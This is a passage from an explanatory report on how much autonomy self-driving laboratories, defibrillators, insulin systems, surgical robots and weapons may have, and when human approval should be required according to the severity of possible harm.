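Researchers have proposed several scales of laboratory autonomy, mostly modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. One scale, which runs from L0 (no automation) to L5 (full autonomy), accompanied a survey of 102 people in materials science, some of whom preferred partial automation for certain work. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, has a scale with the same end points. Its levels describe people's role, while Tobias and Wahab's describe how much of the science the machine can do.

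| Level | *Safe-SDL* | Tobias and Wahab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person controls everything and AI advises | Not used |
| 1 | A person approves each step | Machines help with set tasks, such as dispensing liquids |
| 2 | AI acts while a person monitors continuously | Software takes on some intellectual work, such as drafting a protocol |
| 3 | AI acts alone within strict limits, with a person on standby | The system completes whole cycles and needs people only for anomalies |
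| 4 | AI runs for long periods with occasional oversight | The system also revises the hypotheses people gave it |
| 5 | AI is fully independent, which is only a theoretical possibility | The system does all the research, given only a broad goal |

A laboratory that revised its own hypotheses but waited for a chemist's approval at each step could be at level 4 in the right-hand column and level 1 in the middle one. Only the middle column could serve as an autonomy threshold.

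Estimates of how autonomous laboratories are differ for similar reasons. Tobias and Wahab put most self-driving laboratories at level 3 and a few at level 4. According to C&I's *Letting robots into the lab could speed up science. Here's how* (2025), the computer scientist Ron Alterovitz thinks that most laboratories are at level 1 or 2 and that none has reached level 4. He was talking about laboratories in general, and his group has its own five-level scale, on which level 4 requires robots to cope with unusual conditions by themselves.

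Laboratory automation is further behind in biology. A 2026 review of bioprocess engineering (the use of living cells to make drugs and other products), as summarised by The Medicine Maker, placed most current automation at levels 1 to 2. The reviewers attributed this to the complexity and variability of living things and to safety and regulatory requirements. They recommended hybrid laboratories in which a person must check any measurement outside the expected range. They also noted that self-driving laboratories have worked with about 1 to 250 millilitres, while pilot plants and factories use 50 to 200,000 litres. A robot's good record with a flask is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform with a large tank, where a leak could also do far more harm.

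Liu and colleagues' agent would be at about level 3 in the middle column, because it had approved limits and a researcher could step in. It is one of the clearest 2026 examples of an AI agent choosing what a real instrument does next, but it ran only one instrument rather than a whole laboratory.

### Existing rules already grade severity

In the United States, an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, requires employers that run chemical laboratories to write a chemical hygiene plan. The plan must identify the operations that need the employer's approval before anyone begins them, and the employer chooses which ones. One university might require approval for any reaction left to heat overnight, while another might require it only for work with explosives.

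The plan must also provide extra protection for people who work with particularly hazardous substances, including some carcinogens, substances that harm reproduction, and those with high acute toxicity. OSHA's labelling rules grade toxicity more finely, using categories from the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System. A chemical belongs in the most toxic category if swallowing 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight would kill half of the test animals. In the fourth category, that dose is between 300 and 2,000 milligrams per kilogram.

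Biology has an even clearer scale. American guidance describes four biosafety levels, which combine working practices, equipment and building design.

| Biosafety level | Typical organisms | Typical containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Ordinary bench and good hygiene |
| 2 | Cause disease of moderate severity | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates splashes or aerosols |
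| 3 | May cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | All open work in cabinets; air flows into the laboratory, not out |
| 4 | Pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, often with no vaccine or treatment | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

The guidance's grading depends on severity, but also on how an organism spreads, whether doctors can treat the disease and what the laboratory intends to do. For example, a laboratory can handle blood samples containing HIV at level 2 but should use level 3 practices to grow the virus in large volumes.

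Some of these rules come close to a severity-based limit. Under the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines, a local biosafety committee must approve many genetic engineering experiments in advance. The guidelines have long also required NIH approval for experiments with genes that encode exceptionally potent toxins, which they define by lethal dose. So someone who wants laboratories to follow their own norms is already committed to treating more severe dangers more strictly.

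However, these approvals cover an operation or a project rather than each act. Once a university has approved overnight heating, the OSHA standard doesn't require further consent each time a robot turns on the heater. The rules specify the room, equipment and training a dangerous job needs, but not how much of the job a machine may decide for itself. European research laboratories depend on such norms even more, since the AI Act exempts systems built solely for research.

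The rules are also written for human workers. OSHA defines laboratory scale by containers that one person can handle easily and safely, a limit that doesn't suit a robot arm that could lift fifty kilograms. Its exposure limits protect employees, but a robot may run overnight with no employee in the room. Biosafety practices include washing hands and reporting illness, which apply to people rather than robots.

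Taking people out of the room can make an accident less severe. In December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was transferring a chemical that ignites in air when her syringe came apart. She died of her burns. If a robot had made the same mistake in an empty room, the accident might have destroyed only the robot and the fume hood. But in an empty room, nobody smells the solvent or notices that the cooling water has stopped. When OSHA issued the standard in 1990, it included non-binding advice to leave the lights on and put a sign on the door during unattended operations. It also advised making sure that toxic substances would stay contained if a service such as cooling water failed, which is still good advice when a robot does the work.

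### Checking a command before a robot moves

*Safe-SDL* tries to turn rules like these into limits that software can enforce. Its starting point is what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", meaning that a command can be perfectly valid as computer code and still cause an explosion. It proposes putting every physical operation through six steps:

1. The planning software requests a change, and the system records the request and the reasoning behind it.
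2. The system reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. A simulation of the laboratory runs the whole operation, not only its end state.
4. The system compares the simulated run with the permitted limits, such as maximum pressures and lists of chemicals that must not meet.
5. If the run passes, the equipment carries it out, and stops if the sensors depart too far from the prediction.
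6. The system confirms that the result matches the request and releases the equipment.

A failure at the fourth or fifth step aborts the operation. In the paper's main example, an AI planner issues a command to inject a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts the temperature would spike to 300°C, more than the reactor's cooling could handle, and the system rejects the command. The planner then issues a command to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this version passes.

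While the equipment is running, a second safeguard, called a control barrier function, corrects commands that would take it too close to a limit. Let *h* be the distance to the limit, so that for a reactor at temperature *T* with a maximum of *T*ₘₐₓ, *h* = *T*ₘₐₓ − *T*. The controller allows only commands for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. For the reactor, this means that the temperature may rise no faster than *γ*(*T*ₘₐₓ − *T*). With a maximum of 80°C and *γ* equal to 0.1 per minute, it may rise by 2 degrees a minute at 60°C, but by only 0.2 degrees a minute at 78°C. If the AI's command satisfies the condition, the controller leaves it alone. Otherwise the controller substitutes the closest command that does.

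This guarantee holds only if the controller has enough power over the reaction. If the mixture produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no available command will satisfy the condition, so the simulation has to detect the problem beforehand. But the simulation is reliable only for chemistry that people already understand. *Safe-SDL* sensibly recommends conservative assumptions for new reactions, but studying new reactions is the main reason to build such a laboratory.

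The paper has little direct evidence that the whole system works. It relies on other researchers' benchmarks, which show that AI models miss laboratory hazards, and on descriptions of existing systems that use some of the same safeguards. The benchmarks are a good reason to want a check, but they don't measure how many dangerous commands this one would stop or how many safe ones it would block. The paper leaves results from deployment to future versions.

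*Safe-SDL* would also let a system gain autonomy, moving from level 2 to level 3, after enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds". By the 3/*p* rule for error-free trials, 300 such operations give 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about one in a hundred. That may be acceptable for moving water between tubes, but it is too lenient for a reaction that could kill someone.

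Other proposals give people a larger role or involve them later. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) uses the simulation check and adds a reconstruction of each run, matching the robot's code with video so that scientists can find out what went wrong. Reviewing the reconstruction can improve later runs but can't prevent an accident in the first. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and urges researchers to prioritize safety as the range of automated chemistry grows. Tobias and Wahab are more specific about what people should do. They ask developers to provide plain-language summaries so that people can review plans properly, and they want a supervisor to have the authority to stop any experiment and legal responsibility to stay with people.

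### How well models and robots recognise danger

If AI models recognised hazards as well as chemists do, there would be less need for outside checks. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 164 laboratory tasks, using pictures from cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. It bases the tasks on the OSHA standard and sorts them into four tiers. The robot may act alone in the first tier, must verify or correct its work in the second, must stop and alert someone in the third, and must refuse in the fourth. This turns a sector's rules into a severity scale that limits what a robot may do, although nobody is obliged to use it.

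| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Overall safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% |

The safety score comes from a harder test, in which a model had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan what to do. The models did much worse on this than on multiple-choice questions, while humans did only slightly worse. Apparently, a model can answer questions about a safety rule correctly but fail to identify a violation of that rule in a picture.

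Newer models have come out since the test, so the gap may have narrowed. GPT-5.2 also helped write the tasks, which could have raised its score. A model's answer about a picture is only indirect evidence of what a robot would do, because a robot might stop for other reasons, or plan correctly and still drop the flask.

*PREVENT* (2025) points out that the laser and force sensors on mobile robots cannot detect a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a small spill in their way. In *Navigating the path to autonomy* (2026), Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues report that a slightly misaligned robot in their laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory picked up a whole plate of samples when it was only supposed to collect more liquid. *Safe-SDL* lists worse incidents, including reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended and robots that combined incompatible chemicals after misidentifying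 one of them. There is no good count of how often such incidents happen, so it's hard to say whether self-driving laboratories are safer than ordinary ones.

### One overnight run

Suppose a robot has two jobs on the same night. At ten o'clock it pumps a common solvent from a closed bottle into a vessel in a fume hood. At two in the morning it adds the other ingredients and heats the mixture to 60°C, and the reaction gives off more heat. Spilled solvent would evaporate up the hood, but a runaway reaction could burst the vessel and kill anyone nearby.

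| Rule | Solvent transfer | Heated reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-based limit | No human role | Human approval at two o'clock |
| OSHA standard | No approval unless the employer's plan requires it | Approval of the operation beforehand, if the plan lists it |
| Sun and colleagues' tiers | Act alone, or verify the volume | Stop and alert someone if there is a hazard |
| *Safe-SDL* | Run if the simulation passes | Run if the simulation passes, with a person on standby at level 3 |
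| Tobias and Wahab | Approval of the plan and code beforehand | The same, with a supervisor able to stop it |

Only the severity-based limit requires someone to be awake at two o'clock to approve the reaction. The laboratory can easily comply by moving the reaction to nine in the morning. The danger of waiting, *d* in the inequality for when approval is worthwhile, is close to zero for most chemistry, so severity-based limits suit laboratories much better than they suit defibrillators. The main exceptions are mixtures that become unstable if they stand too long. For those, the chemist should approve the whole sequence before the robot starts it, or leave it until morning.

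The table has a flaw, however, because it treats the two jobs separately. Suppose the reaction releases 40,000 joules into 200 grams of mixture, nearly all of it solvent, and that warming one gram by one degree takes 2 joules. If no heat escapes and nothing boils, the temperature rises by

40,000 ÷ (200 × 2) = 100 degrees.

If the pump delivered only half the solvent at ten o'clock, there would be about 100 grams of mixture, and the temperature would rise by 200 degrees. An error in the seemingly harmless solvent transfer would therefore double the danger of the later step. A severity-based limit has to include the harm a step can cause later in the run, so the transfer also counts as potentially lethal.

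Instead of watching the pump, a chemist could put the vessel on a scale and program the heater to stay off if the weight is too low. This would probably catch a missing 100 grams more reliably than a tired person would, and it would cost less. The laboratory could also lock the room overnight so a burst vessel would be less likely to hurt anyone, as long as a fire couldn't spread to the rest of the building.

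### Pathogens and highly toxic agents

Self-driving laboratories usually work with small quantities, which limits the harm from most chemical accidents. Tobias and Wahab caution that this may not help with dangerous organisms, which can multiply after they escape. A few highly toxic substances are also dangerous in small amounts. The argument for a severity-based limit is strongest in these cases, because learning by trial and error would be too dangerous.

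The harm could also be deliberate. Coscientist is an AI system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Tobias and Wahab quote its developers' warning that such a system could let malicious people with no training carry out dangerous experiments. Human approval is no protection if the person giving it means harm, so it has to come from somebody independent, as it does when a biosafety committee reviews a project.

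Restricting what the machine can access may be more effective. *Safe-SDL* proposes a list of permitted materials, enforced by separate safety software, so the limit would still hold if someone tricked the planning model into cooperating. It would also block attempts to make prohibited compounds, because a dangerous product can have ordinary ingredients. Companies that run experiments for remote customers can screen orders in a similar way. Coscientist's developers consider such monitored laboratories safer than unmonitored machines connected to the internet, although a knowledgeable person is less likely to be close enough to notice an accident in time.

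Biosafety committees would have to adapt too. They normally approve a project from a written description and assume that the scientists will return if they want to do something substantially different. Software that redesigns the experiment every night could depart far from that description through a series of changes that each look unimportant. The committee would need to approve a range of organisms, genetic changes and quantities, and the laboratory would need to keep the software within that range until the committee has met again.

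## Clinical devices and surgical robots

Waiting for approval does little harm in most laboratories, but it can kill a patient in cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association estimates that survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute between collapse and the first shock if nobody gives CPR, and by 3 to 4% if somebody does. Defibrillators are therefore the hardest case for a limit based on severity of harm, because their mistakes can also kill.

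### Shocks without a doctor

Automated external defibrillators hang on the walls of airports, gyms and offices. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the machine analyses the heart's rhythm. If it finds no rhythm that a shock could correct, it won't deliver a shock, even if the bystander presses the button. If it finds such a rhythm, most models charge and prompt the bystander to press the button. Fully automatic models give a warning and then deliver the shock themselves.

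Before pressing a defibrillator's shock button, a bystander checks that nobody is touching the patient, which protects the people nearby. Pressing the button looks like human approval of the machine's diagnosis, but the machine makes the medical decision because most bystanders can't read a heart rhythm.

In *Outcomes of Rapid Defibrillation by Security Officers after Cardiac Arrest in Casinos* (2000), Valenzuela, Roe and colleagues studied 105 people who collapsed with ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Casino security officers treated them with automated external defibrillators (AEDs), and 53% survived to leave hospital. Among patients whose collapse was witnessed, 74% survived if the first shock came within three minutes and 49% if it came later. Paramedics took almost ten minutes to arrive, on average, so a rule requiring their approval would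 have used up the time in which a shock works best.

Doctors were slower to accept the implanted defibrillator. In 1972 Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who had helped develop the modern external defibrillator, and his colleague Paul Axelrod dismissed the idea as an imperfect solution in search of a practical use. Surgeons implanted the first one in a patient in 1980. The early recipients had already survived at least two cardiac arrests, and without the device they would probably have had a third with no defibrillator nearby. Trials later justified implanting the device in people at lower risk. The MADIT II trial, published in 2002, enrolled 1,232 patients with hearts weakened by an earlier heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one.

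*Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks in MADIT II* (Daubert, Zareba and colleagues, 2008) found that 11.5% of the patients with an implanted defibrillator received at least one unnecessary shock, and that such shocks made up 31% of all shock episodes. Usually the device had misclassified a fast but less dangerous rhythm as a lethal one. Unnecessary shocks are painful and frightening but rarely fatal.

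Suppose a doctor reviewed every shock within one minute and never made a mistake. Out of 100 episodes like those in MADIT II, 69 would be appropriate, and a minute's delay would cause about five deaths if survival fell by 7 percentage points (69 × 0.07). The doctor would also prevent 31 unnecessary shocks, but about one in six of those would have to be fatal to offset the deaths from the delay. The delay would actually cause fewer than five deaths, since some of the 69 patients would still have a pulse or would recover without treatment. Even so, requiring approval fails the earlier inequality by a wide margin, and real doctors would take longer than a minute and make mistakes.

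Cardiologists found that a better way to reduce the errors was to change the operating conditions so that the device still acted without human involvement, but in fewer situations. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (2012), Moss, Schuger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings. With conventional settings, the device treated rhythms of 170 beats a minute or more within a few seconds. The second group's devices treated only rhythms of 200 or more. The third group's waited longer before treating, up to a minute for the slower of the fast rhythms, in case the rhythm stopped by itself. Over about a year and a half, 20% of patients with conventional settings received inappropriate treatment, compared with 4% and 5% in the other groups. Deaths were also lower with the 200-beat setting, at 3.2% against 6.6% for conventional settings.

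### Insulin while the patient sleeps

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin and have to supply it themselves every day for life. Too much can cause unconsciousness and death within hours, and too little can also be fatal. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and an algorithm that adjusts the dose about every five minutes. A patient who had to approve each adjustment would get 288 requests a day, many of them during sleep.

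Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested an automated insulin-delivery system in a trial of 168 people, reported in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Among patients who used the system, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% in the comparison group, which used a sensor and a pump without the automation.

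Most automated insulin delivery systems are called "hybrid" because the patient still has to report meals. Insulin from a pump takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, while food can raise glucose much faster, so an algorithm that waits for the rise will respond too late. The patient therefore estimates the carbohydrates in a meal, enters the number and confirms the dose. With the iLet, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2023, the patient enters only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller for them. The patient also has to replace the sensor and the pump's tubing, prepare for exercise and respond to alarms.

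An insulin system makes small, frequent adjustments by itself, but the patient approves the large mealtime dose because the patient knows about the meal before the sensor can detect its effect. A severity-based limit would also single out the large dose, but because it could do more harm.

### How regulators grade devices

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much regulation the FDA needs to be reasonably confident that they are safe and effective. Class I devices, such as bandages and tongue depressors, mostly need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as infusion pumps. Class III includes devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm. These usually need premarket approval, for which the maker must submit scientific evidence, normally from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

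Most Class II devices that need review go through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the "predicate". The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker can ask for a "De Novo" classification. If the FDA agrees, makers of later devices can use it as their predicate.

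These classes don't measure autonomy. Implanted defibrillators and AEDs are in Class III, but so is a mechanical heart valve, which makes no decisions. In 2016 the FDA approved the first hybrid insulin system as a Class III device, and in 2019 it created a Class II category for algorithms that control compatible pumps. Insulin overdoses were still as lethal and the algorithms had no less autonomy, but regulators knew more about how to control the risk. Experience with AEDs instead led to stricter regulation. After about 72,000 reports of failures in a decade, the FDA decided in 2015 that every AED needed premarket approval. It asked for better evidence about the devices but didn't require a doctor to be present when they were used.

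Software that isn't part of a physical device has a separate international scheme. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed four categories based on the patient's condition and how important the software's output is to the patient's care.

| State of the patient | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
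|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV covers software with the greatest potential effect on the patient, such as a program that analyses a brain scan to decide on treatment for an acute stroke. A program that only gives the same patient's doctor background information would be in category II.

The table is close to a severity scale because it leaves out the probability of an error. It also leaves out who acts on the output. Suppose one program calculates a drug dose for a critically ill patient and shows it to a nurse, while another sends the dose straight to a pump. Both programs are in category IV because their outputs determine treatment, but the nurse has a chance to notice a misplaced decimal point only with the first. The table also excludes software built into a defibrillator or a surgical robot. A regulator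 could use the table to decide how much evidence to require, but would need a separate rule for when a human must approve the output.

Standards bodies have addressed autonomy separately, in the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 (2017). According to Nagy and Haidegger's *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022), the report describes a medical device's degree of autonomy by four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Unlike Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, these separate proposing a plan from choosing it, which matters in surgery. The report gives guidance on describing autonomy and assessing its risks, but sets no maximum degree of autonomy.

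### The robots the FDA has cleared

Most surgical robots have almost no autonomy. With the da Vinci, the best-known one, the surgeon sits at a console and controls every movement of the instruments. Lee, Baker and colleagues (*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, 2024) examined how far other robots had gone beyond this. They searched a register of devices and two FDA databases of clearances between 2015 and 2023, and screened 37,981 records. Grouping versions of the same machine left 49 robots. They assigned each robot a level from 1 to 5, based on the most autonomous thing it could do.

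| Level | Who does what | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon selects a preprogrammed action and supplies the details, and the robot carries it out | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the patient, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out | 3 |
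| 4, high-level autonomy | The robot selects the plan, and can finish the operation without help once the surgeon approves | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without needing approval | 0 |

The level 3 robots mill bone for knee and hip replacements, guide needles for prostate biopsies, and extract hair follicles for transplants. At this level the surgeon approves a plan rather than each cut. While the TSolution One mills the bone, the surgeon supervises by watching a monitor and the cutting tool.

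All 49 robots were in Class II, regardless of their level of autonomy. This followed a 1993 precedent, when the FDA cleared AESOP, a robot that positions the surgeon's camera, as a Class II device. Lee and colleagues argue that regulation has not kept up. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that the surgeon continuously controls the instruments. That description doesn't fit a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

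Whether a single class is a mistake depends on what the classes are for. A da Vinci, at level 1, can tear a major artery, while the worst error of the hair transplant robot, at level 3, would normally be far less serious. If the FDA had ranked the two by autonomy, it would have put the less dangerous machine in the higher class. Lee and colleagues concede that the risk depends on the procedure and that levels of autonomy can't fully capture it. A severity-based limit would have to grade operations too, since the same robot might be used to remove a gallbladder or to work beside the aorta.

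The stronger complaint is about evidence. Each 510(k) clearance compares a new robot with an earlier one, so a series of small changes can lead to a machine very different from the first, a problem known as "predicate creep". Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots. Such data were more common for the more autonomous robots. All three at level 3 had them, as did three of the four at level 2 and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The demand for evidence may therefore have risen with autonomy even though the device class didn't, but seven robots at levels 2 and 3 are too few to be sure. Lee and colleagues also found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that the robots' FDA summaries did not mention.

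Levels can mislead in other ways. The Senhance, a level 2 robot, has automated camera control, which is a very different task from cutting. Surgical scales also disagree, as laboratory scales do. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on operating rooms, places robotic bone milling at level 4, although Lee and colleagues put the same kind of work at level 3. The article also places laser eye surgery at level 4, because the lasers cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence after the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye.

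### Robots that learned to operate

Milling robots can follow a plan drawn from a scan because bone keeps its shape. Soft organs stretch, slip and bleed, so a plan made beforehand soon stops matching the patient. The STAR robot, which sewed intestine together in living pigs in a study published in 2022, relied on markers on the tissue and hand-written planning software. More recent robots learn by imitating surgeons.

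In the best-known experiment, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested a robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which it had seen in training. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the team focused on the part of the operation in which a duct and an artery are clipped shut and then cut, though some news reports described the robot as removing the gallbladders. It succeeded on all eight without a person taking over. According to *ImitateCholec*, an article about the training data, the clipping and cutting takes 17 tasks, which the robot learned from over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 other gallbladders.

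Errors accumulate over a sequence of 17 tasks. A robot that completed each task 97% of the time would finish all 17 only about 60% of the time (0.97¹⁷). Kim and colleagues therefore trained the robot to recover from mistakes. Every three seconds, one AI model uses the camera images to generate an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as moving the right arm away. Another model converts the instruction into about two seconds of movement. To teach recovery, people deliberately put the robot in bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and then demonstrated how to get out of them. In the test, the robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. Once, it was about to clip both tubes together, and a correction made it clip only one.

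People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse normally would. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was about 41% slower. The tissue also didn't breathe or bleed, although the robot coped when the team added red dye. Eight successes out of eight are a small sample. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05.

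Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) went further by operating on living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, they put sensors on a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix from four rabbits. They used these recordings to train a policy, the software that turns camera images into movements, for two robot arms. They then tested it on four other rabbits, with an electrically heated instrument for cutting. The policy completed the operation in three, taking 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, an arm started in a bad position, so a safety mechanism stopped it before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

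The surgeon set up the instruments, chose when each phase began (approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, and cutting) and could take over at any moment. A human therefore approved each phase and supervised the movements within it. Yee and colleagues had wanted software to recognise the phases, but during the operations the software agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. They do not claim full autonomy.

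In preliminary tests, the team compared 31 versions of the software in a simulator, partly by how closely each one reproduced the surgeon's recorded movements. Across one series of versions, the imitation became more accurate, but dangerous strain at the point where the instruments enter the body rose from 6% of trials to 69%. A regulator who relied on the accuracy score would have preferred the more dangerous versions. Counting violations alone wouldn't work either, since the team points out that a robot that does nothing never commits one.

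Other researchers have automated the work of surgical assistants. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a learned policy grasped and stretched the bowel of live pigs while a person controlled another instrument. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that adjusted the camera view throughout whole operations on living soft tissue. Compared with a human assistant, it improved the view and reduced reported workload. A robot can look more autonomous than it is. UC San Diego has described humanoid robots that took part in gallbladder removals in 2026, but surgeons controlled them remotely, so the robots operated at level 1.

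Autonomous surgery on human patients has advanced furthest in operations on bone. Monogram Technologies said in July 2025 that its robot had performed the first "fully autonomous" knee replacement with a saw on a patient, in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reported that the operation was part of a trial with a planned 102 knee replacements and three months of follow-up. Zimmer Biomet's *Three Things You Won’t Want to Miss at the 2026 AAOS Annual Meeting* calls the version in trials "surgeon-guided fully autonomous", which suggests that a surgeon still has a substantial role. A semi-autonomous version received 510(k) clearance in March 2025. There is nothing comparable for soft tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review of AI in chest cancer surgery, reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI on patients.

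### Why surgeons keep control

Surgeons may be keeping control because robots aren't good enough, because the law holds surgeons responsible, or because the profession expects it. All three reasons currently support surgeons keeping control, so their separate effects are hard to measure, but comparing different kinds of surgery helps.

Technical limits explain most of the difference in autonomy between bone and soft-tissue surgery. Surgeons already let machines mill a hip or reshape a cornea, and in both cases the surgeon can hold the target still and the machine can follow a programmed sequence. If custom or fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle, surgeons would presumably insist on doing this work by hand too. In the rabbit operations, the surgeon chose the phases because the software couldn't recognise them. Better software might remove that need without any change in law or professional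 attitudes.

Asking a surgeon to approve a plan or a phase is also practical, because the surgeon is already in the operating room, approval takes little extra time, and a short pause is usually safe. When a person's heart stops at home, no clinician is there to give approval, and a short pause can be dangerous. Even in surgery, though, approving every movement would be impractical. In the rabbits, the heated instrument was on for only three to five seconds, and approving each tenth of a second of movement would take a surgeon about as much effort as holding the instrument.

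Liability gives the surgeon a reason to stay in charge even when the robot works well. Lee and colleagues observe that, under the FDA's description of these machines, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. At levels 2 and 3, makers reduce risk by having the surgeon make the final decision about what the robot should do, which also keeps the surgeon responsible. Courts may also hold others responsible. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), which concerned a patient injured during a da Vinci operation, the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's dangers.

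Moving highly autonomous robots into Class III, as some specialists expect, could make this problem worse. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a device's maker from many claims under state law that the device was unsafe. A 510(k) clearance generally does not. Patients would get a better-tested robot but might find it harder to sue its maker after an accident. The surgeon and the hospital would then be the obvious defendants, which would give the surgeon good reason to stay at the controls. A legislature could avoid this by making the manufacturer liable for what the robot does while it is in control, much as Britain has done for self-driving cars.

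Professional custom seems to affect which jobs surgeons hand over to robots first. Surgeons have always let assistants hold the camera and pull tissue out of the way, and researchers have automated both jobs in live operations. Axel Krieger, who led the gallbladder research, told Courthouse News that his team's technology "frees up the surgeon to play a supervisory role". Senior surgeons already supervise trainees this way, so custom could support either more or less autonomy for robots. But a trainee can explain what she is about to do and why, and answers for her own mistakes.

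Custom also has formal power. In the United States, the FDA regulates devices but generally leaves the practice of medicine to others, such as the state medical boards that license doctors and the hospitals that decide which of their surgeons may use a robot. Lee and colleagues report a concern that a robot at level 4 or 5 might count as practising medicine, and they want medical societies to help evaluate such machines. Even if the FDA cleared a robot to operate alone, every hospital could still require a surgeon to approve each phase.

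To show how much of surgeons' control depends on custom alone, a robot would have to match them on living soft tissue in a clinical trial, under rules that make someone else liable for its errors. If surgeons still refused to let it operate, they would need a reason other than patient safety. The implanted defibrillator suggests that many would change their minds. Within about thirty years, cardiologists went from doubting its usefulness to implanting it as a precaution.

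## Weapons systems

Many weapons are meant to kill, whereas a defibrillator or a surgical robot kills only when something goes wrong. A severity-based limit that counted every death would require the same human approval for a missile aimed at an enemy warship as for one that might hit a hospital. For weapons, such a limit should therefore count only harm to the wrong people and attacks that start or widen a war.

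The US Department of Defense's main policy on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, focuses on this narrower harm. It aims to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less damaging. The term covers force used against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, and force that harms bystanders more than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive accepts some of this risk because an army could eliminate it only by "never engaging targets".

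A military lawyer assessing deaths has to ask who was killed, which a hospital regulator can count deaths without doing. A soldier who is a lawful target becomes protected as soon as he drops his rifle and raises his hands. The severity of a mistake also depends on who else is nearby, so a torpedo that picks its own target is more dangerous in a shipping lane than in an empty sea.

Escalation is even harder to grade. In November 2015 a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian bomber that Turkey said had spent 17 seconds in its airspace. One of the two crew members died, and the incident caused a crisis between Russia and a NATO member. If the worst credible harm includes a war, almost any weapon near a tense border belongs in the top band of severity, and the scale no longer distinguishes between them.

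### Three classes of weapon

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target.

| Class | What the weapon does once activated | Human role in selecting targets |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator selected | Approval |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | Supervision |
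| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | Possibly none |

Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may still perform most other functions by itself, including determining when to fire.

A weapon's class can depend on how its crew uses it. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody can correct them. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the missile will detect only the targets the operator chose. The same missile might lock on to something else first if the crew fired it into a crowded strait.

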